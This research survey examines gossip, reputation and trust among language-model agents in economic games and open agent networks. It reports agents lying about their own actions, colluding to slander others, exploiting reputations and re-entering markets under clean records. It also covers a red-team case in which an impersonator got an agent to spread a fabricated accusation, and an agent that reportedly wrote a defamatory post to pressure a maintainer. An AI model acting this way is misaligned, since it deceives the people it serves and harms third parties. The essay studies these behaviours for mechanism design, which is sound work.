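Some models act against their own judgement. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked small open models which option was right for a person under pressure, then put each model in that person's position. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can save jobs by understating waiting times. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that reporting the honest figure was right, but entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, about one time in five it took an option it had judged wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also showed a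 gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base model, showed no detectable gap, so the difference appears to come from later training.

The models could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, which may explain some of the gap between their judgments and actions. The gap narrowed when they reasoned about the stakes before acting. In a separate set of scenarios, such reasoning made OLMo-3 more likely to follow a written rule, even when doing so harmed an absent third party. An agent that has read a reputation system's assessment norm might likewise follow it, whether the norm is good or bad, but these scenarios were not reputation games.

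*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks separately whether it is right to report someone's conduct, whether people do it, and whether the model would do it. The model's answer to the last question is only a partial guide to how it will act, because it is a statement of intent. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that do well on tests of moral judgement can act destructively as autonomous agents when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure.

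Games in which agents can pay to punish others give mixed evidence. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), older models including GPT-4o gave up part of a $10 reward to cancel the earnings of a player who had proposed an unfair split. The models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* mostly punished generous contributors, although the 32-billion-parameter model targeted low contributors. No agent's reputation was at stake in either design.

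In a case closer to that of A and B, agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* gradually stopped helping a player that always defected. But in that game only the recipient reports on the donor, and this defector never sent reports, so agents could refuse it without risking a bad reputation. That risk is what deters A under image scoring.

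## Does gossip among language-model agents hold up when some of it is false?

In the experiments with records, a central program showed agents exactly what others had done. In other settings, often only the two agents involved see how one treated the other. Everyone else has to rely on gossip, which is what one agent tells others about a third agent's conduct. An agent can use gossip to warn others, but what it tells them may be a mistake or a lie.

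### How much false gossip can cooperation survive?

Suppose A decides whether to help B, and only B sees the decision. As before, let q be the chance that a refusal gives A a bad reputation. Let f be the chance that A gets a bad reputation even though it helped. By refusing, A raises its chance of a bad reputation from f to q, so the condition from the first section becomes

w × (q − f) × b > c.

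A false accusation therefore weakens the incentive to help as much as an unreported refusal does. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.8, helping is the better choice only if q − f exceeds 0.42. If 90 per cent of refusals become known, helping is still the better choice as long as fewer than 48 per cent of helpful acts lead to a bad reputation. If only 60 per cent become known, the limit falls to 18 per cent.

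Witnesses can make honest mistakes, lie for their own benefit or collude. Honest mistakes affect everyone about equally, so the formula shows roughly how many of them a population can tolerate. Colluders, however, lower q for themselves by hiding each other's refusals, and raise f for everyone else by slandering them. The average error rate may then look harmless even though the colluders have little reason to help anybody.

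B also doesn't automatically benefit from reporting honestly. A has already acted by the time B writes the report, so a warning helps only A's later partners. B gains by making A look bad if the two compete for partners, or by flattering A if B hopes for favours from A.

### How ALIGN works

RepuNet had gossip too, but its agents also kept written reputations and could cut links. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested gossip without these additions. In their system, ALIGN, agents learn about strangers only from public messages. Each encounter has an *actor*, a *witness* who sees what the actor does, and an *audience* made up of everyone else. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness. A round has four steps:

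1. The donor reads its own memory and a public log of all earlier messages, then decides whether to help.
2. The recipient sees the decision, chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words.
3. The program adds the message to the log, where every agent can read it from then on.
4. Both agents reflect on how to earn more and store their reflections in memory, along with what happened.

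Messages do not directly affect payoffs. A message's tone adds a judgement to the facts, and a harsh tone suggests that the audience should refuse the donor in future.

The prompts describe every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and contain no instruction to cooperate. In the version with gossip, donors also read that the recipient will publish a permanent message, which may affect how others treat them. The prompts for the version without gossip state that nobody else will learn what the donor did. Some of the difference between the two versions may therefore come from reminding donors about the message, rather than from anything the agents write.

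### An equilibrium that relies on indifferent witnesses

Zhu and colleagues prove that selfish agents will never help if the game has a known final round, or if only the donor and recipient ever learn what the donor did. With public gossip and no known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor, written here as w, is at least c/b. An agent that helps when it is the donor, and receives help when it is the recipient, earns

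−c + wb − w²c + w³b − … = (wb − c)/(1 − w²).

This payoff is at least zero whenever w is at least c/b. Zero is what an agent earns if it refuses and nobody ever helps it again. The requirement on w is the condition above with q = 1 and f = 0.

Those two values require honest witnesses. In the proof, a recipient's message does not affect its own payoff, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Even a tiny bribe or a slight advantage over a rival would therefore make it lie.

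The proof also omits a case. Its donors refuse anyone with a reported refusal in the log, and its recipients report every refusal. Suppose B has such a report and A does not. If A refuses B, as the strategy requires, B reports A, and nobody will ever help A again. A would therefore do better to help B. Image scoring has the same flaw, but the problem is harder here because B is the only witness to its own punishment. B can harm A without lying if it reports the refusal and omits the reason.

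Language-model agents don't have to follow the strategy in the proof. They can look up B's history in the log and conclude that A was right to refuse, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Cooperation with and without gossip

The donation game had nine agents, with a benefit of b = 5, a cost of c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. One pair played in each of the 36 rounds, so every pair met once and each agent was the donor four times. Agents were told in the prompt that the game would continue indefinitely. A prisoner's dilemma with the same benefit and cost had five agents, and both players reported on each other. Each model was run five times on each version. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

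| Model | Donation game, no gossip | Donation game, gossip | Prisoner's dilemma, no gossip | Prisoner's dilemma, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 0% | 95% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 91% | 95% |
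| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 5% | 23% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the other four as chat models. In the donation game with gossip, the two groups cooperated about equally often, averaging 85 and 87 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reasoning models cooperated much more often than the chat models, at 79 per cent against 51. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the cleanest comparison because it was tested with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made little difference to its cooperation in the donation game but raised it from 68 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma.

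Reasoning had a clearer effect on when agents stopped cooperating. When the prompt announced that the game would end after 36 rounds, no reasoning model cooperated more than 2 per cent of the time, even with gossip. GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96 per cent of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 54 per cent. In another test, the prompt set the discount factor to 0.1, below the threshold of c/b = 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning never helped, o4-mini helped 1 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o mini always helped. Kimi-K2 was an exception among the reasoning models and helped 52 per cent of the time.

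The strongest reasoners thus behaved much as the theory predicts for selfish agents, and gossip restrained them only while they had enough to gain from future interactions. They might stop cooperating near the end of a contract or before a planned shutdown. GPT-4o mini's high scores are weaker evidence that gossip restrains agents, since the model also cooperated when it had nothing to gain.

### Investments and product reviews

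In the investment game, an investor hands over part of its resources, the amount triples, and the responder decides how much to return. The investor breaks even if the responder returns one third of the tripled sum. In the version with gossip, both then write about each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning invested nothing without gossip and 70 per cent of its resources with it, and responders returned 47 per cent of the tripled sum on average. With o4-mini, investment rose from nothing to 32 per cent, but responders returned only 25 per cent on average. Kimi-K2 invested nothing in either version.

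Results also varied by model in a market where six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers published reviews. Reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode and from 26 to 99 per cent with Kimi-K2. They made almost no difference with o4-mini, which already chose high quality 82 per cent of the time without them. GPT-4o mini, which was very generous in the donation game, produced high quality only 13 per cent of the time even with reviews.

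### Do the messages need words?

Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1, to test how much the wording contributed. Averaged over the eight models, cooperation in the donation game was 43 per cent when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, 77 per cent when the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, and 86 per cent with full messages. Most of the benefit came from having a shared meaning, which the learners in earlier sections struggled to develop. Language models have already learned what praise and criticism mean. The gap between explained digits and full messages came mainly from the weaker models, whose results varied a lot between runs.

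Removing the reflection step had a less consistent effect across models. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating entirely, while the other six models cooperated at least 97 per cent of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose cooperation rate rose from 60 to 98 per cent.

### A constant defector and a pair of colluders

The first attack on ALIGN used the silent constant defector from the previous section. The other agents gradually stopped helping it. This was an easy case, because the defector neither defended itself nor accused anyone who refused to help it.

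In the second attack, two colluders always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the other agents. With most of the models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking public reports against their own experience and discounting invented criticism.

No pair meets twice in this game, so an agent deciding whether to help A has never dealt with A and can use its own experience only to judge A's accusers. An agent that helped and was then accused by a colluder knows that the colluder lies. Others may have reason to doubt the colluder because they received help from someone it slandered. The log also contains reports about the colluder's own refusals, and it may contain praise for A from other recipients.

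The rules of the game also limit what two colluders can do. With nine agents and the usual rules, they would write at most 8 of the 36 messages. Each pair meets once and only the recipient reports, so only one colluder could praise the other, and only once.

Even agents that believed every accusation would have had a reason to help. A regular donor would meet a colluder in a quarter of its encounters and get a bad report from it whatever it did, so f would be 0.25. If the other recipients reported honestly, q would be 1. That makes q − f 0.75, far above the 0.2 that this game requires because the benefit of help is five times its cost. The agents' scepticism may have contributed, but the test doesn't show how much of the resilience came from the favourable payoffs. A harder test would lower b towards c and add more colluders.

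### Donors who report on themselves

In a third test, donors could publish a true or false account of their own actions alongside the recipient's message. The honesty column shows the share of rounds in which the donor's account was true.

| Model | Cooperation, recipients' reports only | Cooperation, with donors' reports | Donors' honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 100% | 100% | 100% |
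| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |

When some gossip was false, average cooperation under ALIGN fell from 86 to 58 per cent, and three of the eight models lost most of their cooperation. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that ALIGN still promotes cooperation with most models is more reassuring than these figures. Llama 4 Maverick's accounts were true exactly as often as it cooperated, as would happen if it always claimed to have helped. Qwen3 never helped and admitted this only about a third of the time.

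In one of Qwen3's explanations, the donor expected the recipient to contradict its lie. It reasoned that others would be unsure which account to believe, since neither agent had a history yet, and that it would save one unit for certain. This argument has some merit in a first round, because conflicting reports from two unknown agents give the audience little evidence. Letting agents deny an offence can therefore lower q even if every victim reports honestly.

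The models that lied earned low returns, and Zhu and colleagues call the strategy short-sighted. But all agents in a run apparently used the same model, so a lying donor was surrounded by other lying donors. The results therefore show that a population of liars does badly, but not whether a single liar would do badly among honest cooperators. The second question matters more to a designer who expects a few dishonest agents in a mostly honest market.

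### How often do agents report falsely?

Some witnesses in ALIGN also gave false reports without being told to. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3 accused a donor of defecting when the donor had helped it, then advised everyone not to cooperate with that donor. Neither had an obvious motive, so these may have been mistakes, but an audience that sees only the message can't tell a mistake from a lie.

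The tone of a message was also an imperfect guide. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that had seen a defection chose a negative tone only 43 per cent of the time when they ran on reasoning models, and 38 per cent when they ran on chat models. Many of the other messages may have stated the facts neutrally, so these figures don't measure how often the gossip was false.

Two other papers measured lying, but the lies were about the agents' own plans. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gives a model the other agents' public announcements in games such as fishing from a shared stock, and counts a lie whenever the model's action differs from its announcement. It also separates lies that benefit only the liar from those that help or sabotage others. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game tried to influence their neighbours by misstating their intentions,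 but almost never engaged in backstabbing, which the paper classes as the worst style of lying.

Neither result can be used to estimate how often gossip is false. An agent that breaks a promise reveals this as soon as it acts, but a false report about another agent may never be discovered. No 2026 study seems to have measured how often agents misreport others' conduct when they would gain by doing so. A study would need to vary the reporter's incentive, for example by paying it to win customers from the agent it reviews.

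### A fabricated accusation in an open network

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents outside a game. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts, and access to the chat platform Discord and to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

In a follow-up to these tests, one researcher used a method revealed by an earlier test to pose as the owner of an agent called Ash. When the researcher changed their display name to the owner's in an existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused to obey. In a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt, the same display name was enough to get Ash to obey.

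The researcher falsely told Ash that a named person was planning to harm the owner and others, and instructed it to warn all its contacts and ask other agents to write about it on Moltbook. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other recipients. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients contacted the researcher about the message.

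Ash's case shows how much an attacker can achieve with one private conversation. It doesn't show how often agents spread slander, because it is a single case staged by someone who had already found the agent's weakness. In another test, an agent decoded a hidden instruction to publish false warnings and refused to follow it.

In ALIGN, every witness had seen the act it described, and each encounter produced one report by a known participant. A falsely accused agent could also go on to help others, who would then publish reports that contradicted the accusation. Ash, by contrast, had seen nothing and was repeating what it had heard. The accused person was not playing a game, so there were no later rounds in which their conduct could disprove the claim. Recipients who made inquiries had to look for evidence outside the message.

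Another agent also judged Ash hastily. According to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, Ash had published its own account of an earlier incident on Moltbook, and the other agent put Ash on an "arrest list" for accessing and deleting confidential information without permission. But Shapira and colleagues found that the information Ash claimed to have deleted was still recoverable. The other agent had apparently believed Ash's mistaken account without checking it.

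An accuser in an open network may also use gossip for its own gain. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib says an agent wrote a defamatory post about him after he rejected its code. He believes it was trying to shame him into accepting the changes. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case (2026) treats the agent's role as an allegation.

### Weighting reports by the reporter's standing

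One remedy is to give more weight to reports from agents with a good reputation. Listeners in RepuNet did this informally when they considered the teller's reputation. The beta formula from the first section shows how this helps and how it fails. Suppose A has helped four times, but only two recipients reported this honestly, and two colluders reported refusals. Each report is weighted in proportion to its author's standing, which ranges from 0 to 1.

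| Standing of the reporters | Weight of good reports | Weight of bad reports | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Honest reporters 0.8, colluders 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Honest reporters 0.5, colluders 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.41 |

When all reports count equally, A's score is 0.50. Weighting reports by the reporter's reputation raises the score to 0.65 if the colluders are known defectors, but lowers it to 0.41 if the colluders have earned others' trust and the honest reporters are newcomers.

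This remedy looked easier than it is in ALIGN because the colluders defected every time, which ruined their own reputations. A more careful liar would help every partner and lie only about other agents, so its lies would not damage its record as a donor. Because an agent can be generous without being truthful, a reputation system that weights reports should score the accuracy of each agent's reports separately.

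A report's accuracy is hard to measure when only one agent saw the act. A common substitute is to compare each report with what others have written about the same agent, and to discount reporters who disagree with the majority. This would catch a reporter whose false accusations contradict most other reports. But if an agent treats nine partners well and cheats the tenth, the method would also discount the tenth, whose honest report disagrees with the other nine.

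The calculation is also circular, because an agent's standing depends on reports whose weight depends on the standing of other agents. If there are two groups of equal size, one honest and one lying, and each praises its own members and condemns the other group, a newcomer that starts by trusting either group will give its reports more weight, and those reports will support the initial choice. To tell which group is honest, the newcomer needs evidence that doesn't come from the reports, such as its own dealings or a verified record of a transaction.

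Agreement between reporters is weak evidence if they rely on the same source. Shapira and colleagues describe two agents that received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected the claim after the owner assured them, through that same account, that it was still theirs. The agents then treated each other's agreement as extra confirmation. If the claim had been true, the impostor could have given the same assurance, and both agents would have been wrong.

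A system that weighted Ash's email by Ash's standing would have trusted the accusation as much as Ash's contacts trusted Ash, although it came from an impostor with no standing. If ten of those contacts had passed the message on, it might have looked like ten separate reports. A reputation system could limit this by storing who first made a claim and whether that agent saw the act, then counting all repetitions as one report. ALIGN doesn't need such a rule because its witnesses report only their own encounters.

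ALIGN's public log can get too long, since every agent reads all of it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in larger populations, agents could retrieve only the messages about their current partner. This would save space, but unless agents also retrieved each sender's history, they wouldn't see what the sender had written about others or how the sender had behaved. They would lose much of the information they need to spot a slanderer.

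Gossip is safest when listeners can check it for themselves. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Doug warned a second agent, Mira, that a researcher was manipulating them both. Doug listed the researcher's requests step by step, and Mira had received the same ones, so it could compare the warning with its own experience. Mira announced that it would stop complying. The web version of *Agents of Chaos* reports that Mira's memory files contained no lasting entry about this decision, so it is unclear whether the warning would have changed Mira's later behavior.

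## Do agents build trust in order to exploit it?

A reputation system can fail even when every report is true. In *reputation milking*, an agent behaves well until others trust it, then exploits that trust for a gain worth more than the reputation it loses. Because the agent's earlier conduct was good, accurate reports give no warning until after the damage. Whether the exploitation is worthwhile depends on how much the agent can take at once and how much honest business it gives up.

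### When milking pays

Suppose an honest seller earns m in each round, and another round follows with probability w. Counting the current round, it can expect to earn

m + wm + w²m + … = m/(1 − w).

A cheat takes g once, and then nobody deals with it again. Cheating therefore pays when

g > m/(1 − w).

With m = 1 and w = 0.9, the threshold is 10, so a seller deals honestly when cheating would bring in 5 but cheats when it would bring in 50. In a final round w is 0, so the threshold falls to 1 and the seller cheats for any gain above the ordinary profit.

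The formula doesn't include the seller's past. However long its honest record, only the business a seller still expects gives it a reason to stay honest. Requiring a long record before a large deal doesn't change the threshold. A seller that must first complete 20 honest rounds earns m in each of them whether or not it plans to cheat afterwards, so when the large deal arrives it faces the same choice as it would have without the wait. A waiting period does limit how often milkers get the chance to cheat, since with w = 0.9 only about 12 per cent of sellers last 20 rounds.

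Cheating becomes more attractive if some of it goes unnoticed. If buyers hear of it with probability q, the cheat keeps its future business with probability 1 − q, and cheating pays when

g > m + q × w × m/(1 − w).

With q = 0.5, the threshold drops from 10 to 5.5. It drops further if the cheater can return under a new name, which the next section covers.

### Why small deals don't secure a large one

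Some reputation scores barely fall after a large betrayal. *The Beta Reputation System* counts every report equally, whatever the size of the deal, a weakness that Kerr and Cohen (2009) call value imbalance in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*. A seller with 50 good reports has a beta score of (50 + 1)/(50 + 2), or 0.98. If it then cheats on one very large deal, its score falls only to (50 + 1)/(51 + 2), or 0.96, which is still high enough to keep its customers.

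Weighting reports by the value of the deal corrects the score. If the 50 honest deals were worth $1 each and the final, dishonest one $50, the score becomes (50 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 0.5. But by then the seller has the $50. If its future business was worth only $10, even a score of zero would not have deterred it.

To prevent the loss, a system has to limit the size of the deal beforehand. Kerr and Cohen's own earlier system, Basic Trunits, gives sellers units of trust and makes them set some aside for each sale, with more required for larger sales. An honest seller gets back more units than it set aside, while a cheat forfeits them. A seller that has made only a few small deals can't offer a very large one. But the system doesn't deter a seller that is about to leave, because it has no further use for its units. A seller with steady sales also accumulates more units than its business requires,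 so it can cheat, forfeit the surplus, and still make its usual sales.

### Sellers who are all tempted

The threshold above assumes that buyers never forgive. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) allows buyers to forgive, and finds that a seller can betray them regularly and still have customers. In the model, one patient seller faces a long line of buyers, each of whom buys at most once and sees how all earlier sales turned out. Good service costs the seller something, and only the seller knows how much. Every type of seller gains by cutting corners once a buyer trusts it, whereas many older models include a type that is honest by assumption and that others can imitate.

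A numerical example shows how much secrecy is worth. Suppose a trusted seller earns 1 from giving bad service and 1 minus the cost of good service from giving good service. The buyer gains 1 from good service and loses 1 from bad, so buyers trust the seller if they expect good service at least half the time. The cost of good service is either 0.2 or 0.4.

If buyers knew that the seller's cost was 0.4, the seller could earn at most 0.6 per round, which is what it would earn by always serving well. If it could bind itself in advance to serve well exactly half the time, it would earn 0.8. When buyers don't know the cost, a very patient seller can earn at most about 0.71, by Pei's theorem. The seller with the lower cost gains nothing from secrecy, because there is no better type for buyers to mistake it for.

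In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the higher-cost seller earns this extra income by repeatedly building and exploiting its reputation. When buyers are almost certain that its cost is low, it always cuts corners. At other times it serves well often enough to rebuild its reputation, though less often than the low-cost seller does. Buyers slowly learn from this difference, until eventually the learning stops and the seller gains nothing more from hiding its cost. The phase before that point lasts longer when the seller is more patient.

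Buyers in this model know that every seller is tempted to give bad service, and they trust only when the odds favour them. If there are more than two possible costs, a seller whose cost is neither the highest nor the lowest gives good service in the long run exactly as often as buyers require, which is half the time in the example. Pei's results describe the best outcomes for the seller, but the same game also has equilibria in which buyers never trust anyone.

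### Scripted cheats against real trust systems

Kerr and Cohen tested whether simple programs could profit from betrayal. They point out that researchers usually tested trust systems on agents that cheat at random, which are much easier to handle than agents that cheat deliberately. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a scripted attack. Honest sellers made a profit of a quarter of the price, while cheats shipped nothing and kept the full price. Buyers discovered the fraud 14 days later.

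The scripts exploited weaknesses in the systems' rules. Besides value imbalance, Kerr and Cohen list four:

- **Reputation lag.** A seller can continue cheating until the first bad reports arrive.
- **Re-entry.** A seller with a bad reputation opens a new account.
- **Initial window.** Buyers who rely on their own experience are easy to cheat until they have found reliable sellers.
- **Exit.** A seller that is about to leave has no reason to protect its reputation.

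The lag before buyers learn of cheating makes a large difference by itself. Suppose a seller makes one sale a day at a fixed price, earns four times the honest profit on each sale by cheating, and has the same chance of going out of business each day. If buyers found out after the first sale, honesty would be more profitable for any seller that expected to stay in business for more than four days. With a 14-day lag, the seller can cheat on 14 full-price sales before buyers avoid it, so honesty is more profitable only if the seller expects to stay in business for more than about 49 days.

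Kerr and Cohen tested trust systems under favourable conditions, in which buyers always reported truthfully and every buyer received every other buyer's reports. Their agents still cheated profitably against several existing systems, without needing to know which one the market used. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) later proved that a cheat can exploit four such models forever by repeating a suitable cycle of good and bad conduct. A fifth model, AER, resists any single repeating cycle.

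In all this work, people scripted the betrayals and the programs carried them out. The results therefore show that building trust in order to exploit it can succeed, but not that an agent would discover this strategy on its own.

### TruthMarketTwin: what sellers said they would do

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, looked for the same five weaknesses in a market of language-model agents. Their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, has ten sellers and ten buyers who trade for ten rounds. Each product is of high or low quality, and only the seller knows which until the buyer has paid. Before paying, buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's count of good and bad ratings. Ratings become public only after a delay.

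The market sets the prices, so sellers compete only through what they produce and how they describe it.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |

Low-quality goods are also cheaper to make. With its budget of $18 per round, a seller can make four high-quality units and earn $16 honestly, or make nine low-quality ones, misdescribe them all and earn $54.

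In every round, an interviewer outside the market asked each seller how it would act in five situations, each with an honest and an exploitative answer to choose from. The sellers kept no memory of the questions, so the interviews couldn't influence later trades.

| Weakness | Situation in the question | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | The market closes after this round | 100% |
| Re-entry | The seller has many bad reviews and can start again with a clean record | 63% |
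| Initial window | Buyers can't see any history yet | 43% |
| Value imbalance | The seller could cut prices to gain a high rating quickly | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Bad ratings take time to appear | 16% |

Lei and colleagues treat these answers as evidence of intent, but some of the questions measure it poorly. In the re-entry question, they told every seller that it had earned its bad reviews by fraud, even if it had always been honest. The question about value imbalance was about a price cut that the market's rules didn't allow, and cutting prices to win customers isn't dishonest in itself. For the exit question, sellers had to imagine a last round, which is different from planning for one.

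### What the sellers did

Sellers cheated by advertising an average of about 132 low-quality units per run as high quality, or 26 per cent of everything they listed. They also re-entered the market under a clean record 10.6 times per run, roughly once per seller. No prompt told them to cheat, but the instructions came close to suggesting it. They set profit as the seller's only objective, stated that sellers could advertise any quality they liked, and included the profit from misdescribing a product among the examples.

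The timing of low-quality production doesn't suggest that sellers built trust in order to exploit it. In a second set of runs with ratings alone, they produced about 48 low-quality units in the first round and only 10 to 13 in each later round. An agent that wanted to build trust first would have produced fewer at the start and more later. Some of the low-quality units were honestly labelled, so the early peak may reflect experimentation as much as fraud.

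The sellers' behavior in the last round also contradicts their interviews. Every seller said it would switch to low quality if the market were about to close. The sellers knew which round was the last, and if all of them had switched, the number of high-quality goods would have fallen to zero. In this second set of runs, the average was at least 13 in every round. Lei and colleagues do find that sellers who misdescribed goods wrote more about deception in rounds eight to ten. This suggests that some late cheating was deliberate, but they report totals per round and don't track whether individual sellers built good records before cheating.

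Sellers also had little to gain from a good reputation. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so ratings never changed a sale or a price. As Lei and colleagues acknowledge, a seller that understood this would have cheated in every round. The sellers may not have realised it, because their instructions warned that some goods might remain unsold and that a higher rating could attract buyers. Their partial honesty therefore reflects the model's habits or beliefs, and is very little evidence of whether ratings restrain a seller that understands how its market works.

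All buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In *CoopEval*, newer models defected much more than GPT-4o did when nothing restrained them. They might therefore exploit a market like this one more consistently, so the 63 per cent figure for re-entry is not a reliable estimate for current agents.

### The effect of a deposit

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, which they call a warrant. A seller that advertised high quality could stake $8 on the claim. A buyer who received a low-quality product could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the $8, but honest sellers lost nothing.

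A deposit reduces the gain from cheating, whereas a reputation puts future income at risk, so the two act on opposite sides of the milking inequality. A successful challenge turns the cheat's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the $4 from honest selling once p exceeds one quarter. Because this calculation doesn't involve w, a deposit can deter a seller even in its final round, when a reputation no longer can.

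The table shows averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and optional deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Honest high-quality units | 216 | 365 |
| Low-quality units sold as high | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Both sides earned more with deposits, and misdescribed sales fell by about 70 per cent. Lei and colleagues had set out to replicate an earlier experiment with human buyers and language-model sellers, which also found less cheating with deposits.

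It is less clear why the deposits worked. They were optional, and buyers bought everything, so a seller could offer no deposit, lie and keep the full $6. The 14 misdescribed units brought in a reported profit of $84, exactly $6 each, which suggests that no seller who lied lost a deposit. Either those sellers offered no deposit or the buyers didn't challenge them, unless the reported profits leave out forfeited deposits. The other sellers apparently became more honest without anyone paying a penalty, perhaps because the new rules drew their attention to truthful advertising.

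Sellers that calculated their profits more carefully would exploit this gap. Buyers can close it only by refusing any claim of high quality that comes without a deposit. Lei and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium. Honest sellers then always offer the deposit, since it costs them nothing, and liars either lose their deposit or find no buyer.

Lei and colleagues also tested the market under financial pressure by posting alarming messages to the sellers about rising platform fees, a price war or a large loan payment due within days. With deposits, misdescribed sales per run fell from 7.4 to 0 under the fee message and from 9.6 to 1 under the loan message, but only from 9.8 to 8 under the price-war message. They attribute the exception to shrinking profit margins, but the messages didn't change any price or cost in the market, so sellers could only have been reacting to the text of the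 messages. The exception may also be due to chance, since each condition had only five runs and results varied widely between them.

### Lies planned one round ahead

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents planned, announced and did in the same round, whereas TruthMarketTwin asked sellers about imaginary situations. Five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced its move to the others, and then chose its actual move. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it could read in the next round.

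Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent's private plan already contained the move it actually made, and impulsive if the plan matched the announcement but the agent switched moves at the end. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept every announcement in one game and broke 62 per cent in another, while Llama broke between 10 and 99 per cent, depending on the game. In the games where agents broke the most announcements, they had planned more than 90 per cent of the deviations in advance. The clearest example is the diner's dilemma, in which the agents split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent of its announcements in this game, and had almost always planned to.

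The volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone loses unless one agent accepts a lower payoff, produced the opposite result. Only 4.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were premeditated. It broke 10 per cent of its announcements in the first round and more than a third by the fifth, the only case of a model becoming less reliable over time. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to rely on others to volunteer. Of all their results, this one looks most like an agent gradually learning to exploit others.

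An agent can plan a lie for the current round without building trust to exploit later. Many agents lied most in the first round, before anyone had a reason to trust them, and then became more honest. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round and 6 per cent in the second. In a public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude each broke at least 97 per cent of their announcements at the start and less than 10 per cent by the end.

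The premeditation figures also depend on the procedure. The first prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The final prompt repeated the agent's plan, which probably encouraged the agent to follow it. Shi and colleagues stress that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

A broken announcement doesn't always hurt others. In the diner's dilemma, Llama broke 98 per cent of its announcements by announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one. Groups of five Llama agents earned almost as much as they would have by fully cooperating.

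Llama did badly when the other agents ran on a different model. It tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced one, but they ordered expensive meals regardless. Among four Claude agents, one Llama agent earned 0.02 points per round, compared with 2.62 for each of the others. The gap lasted for all ten rounds because Llama kept believing the announcements, even though it saw after every round what the others had really done.

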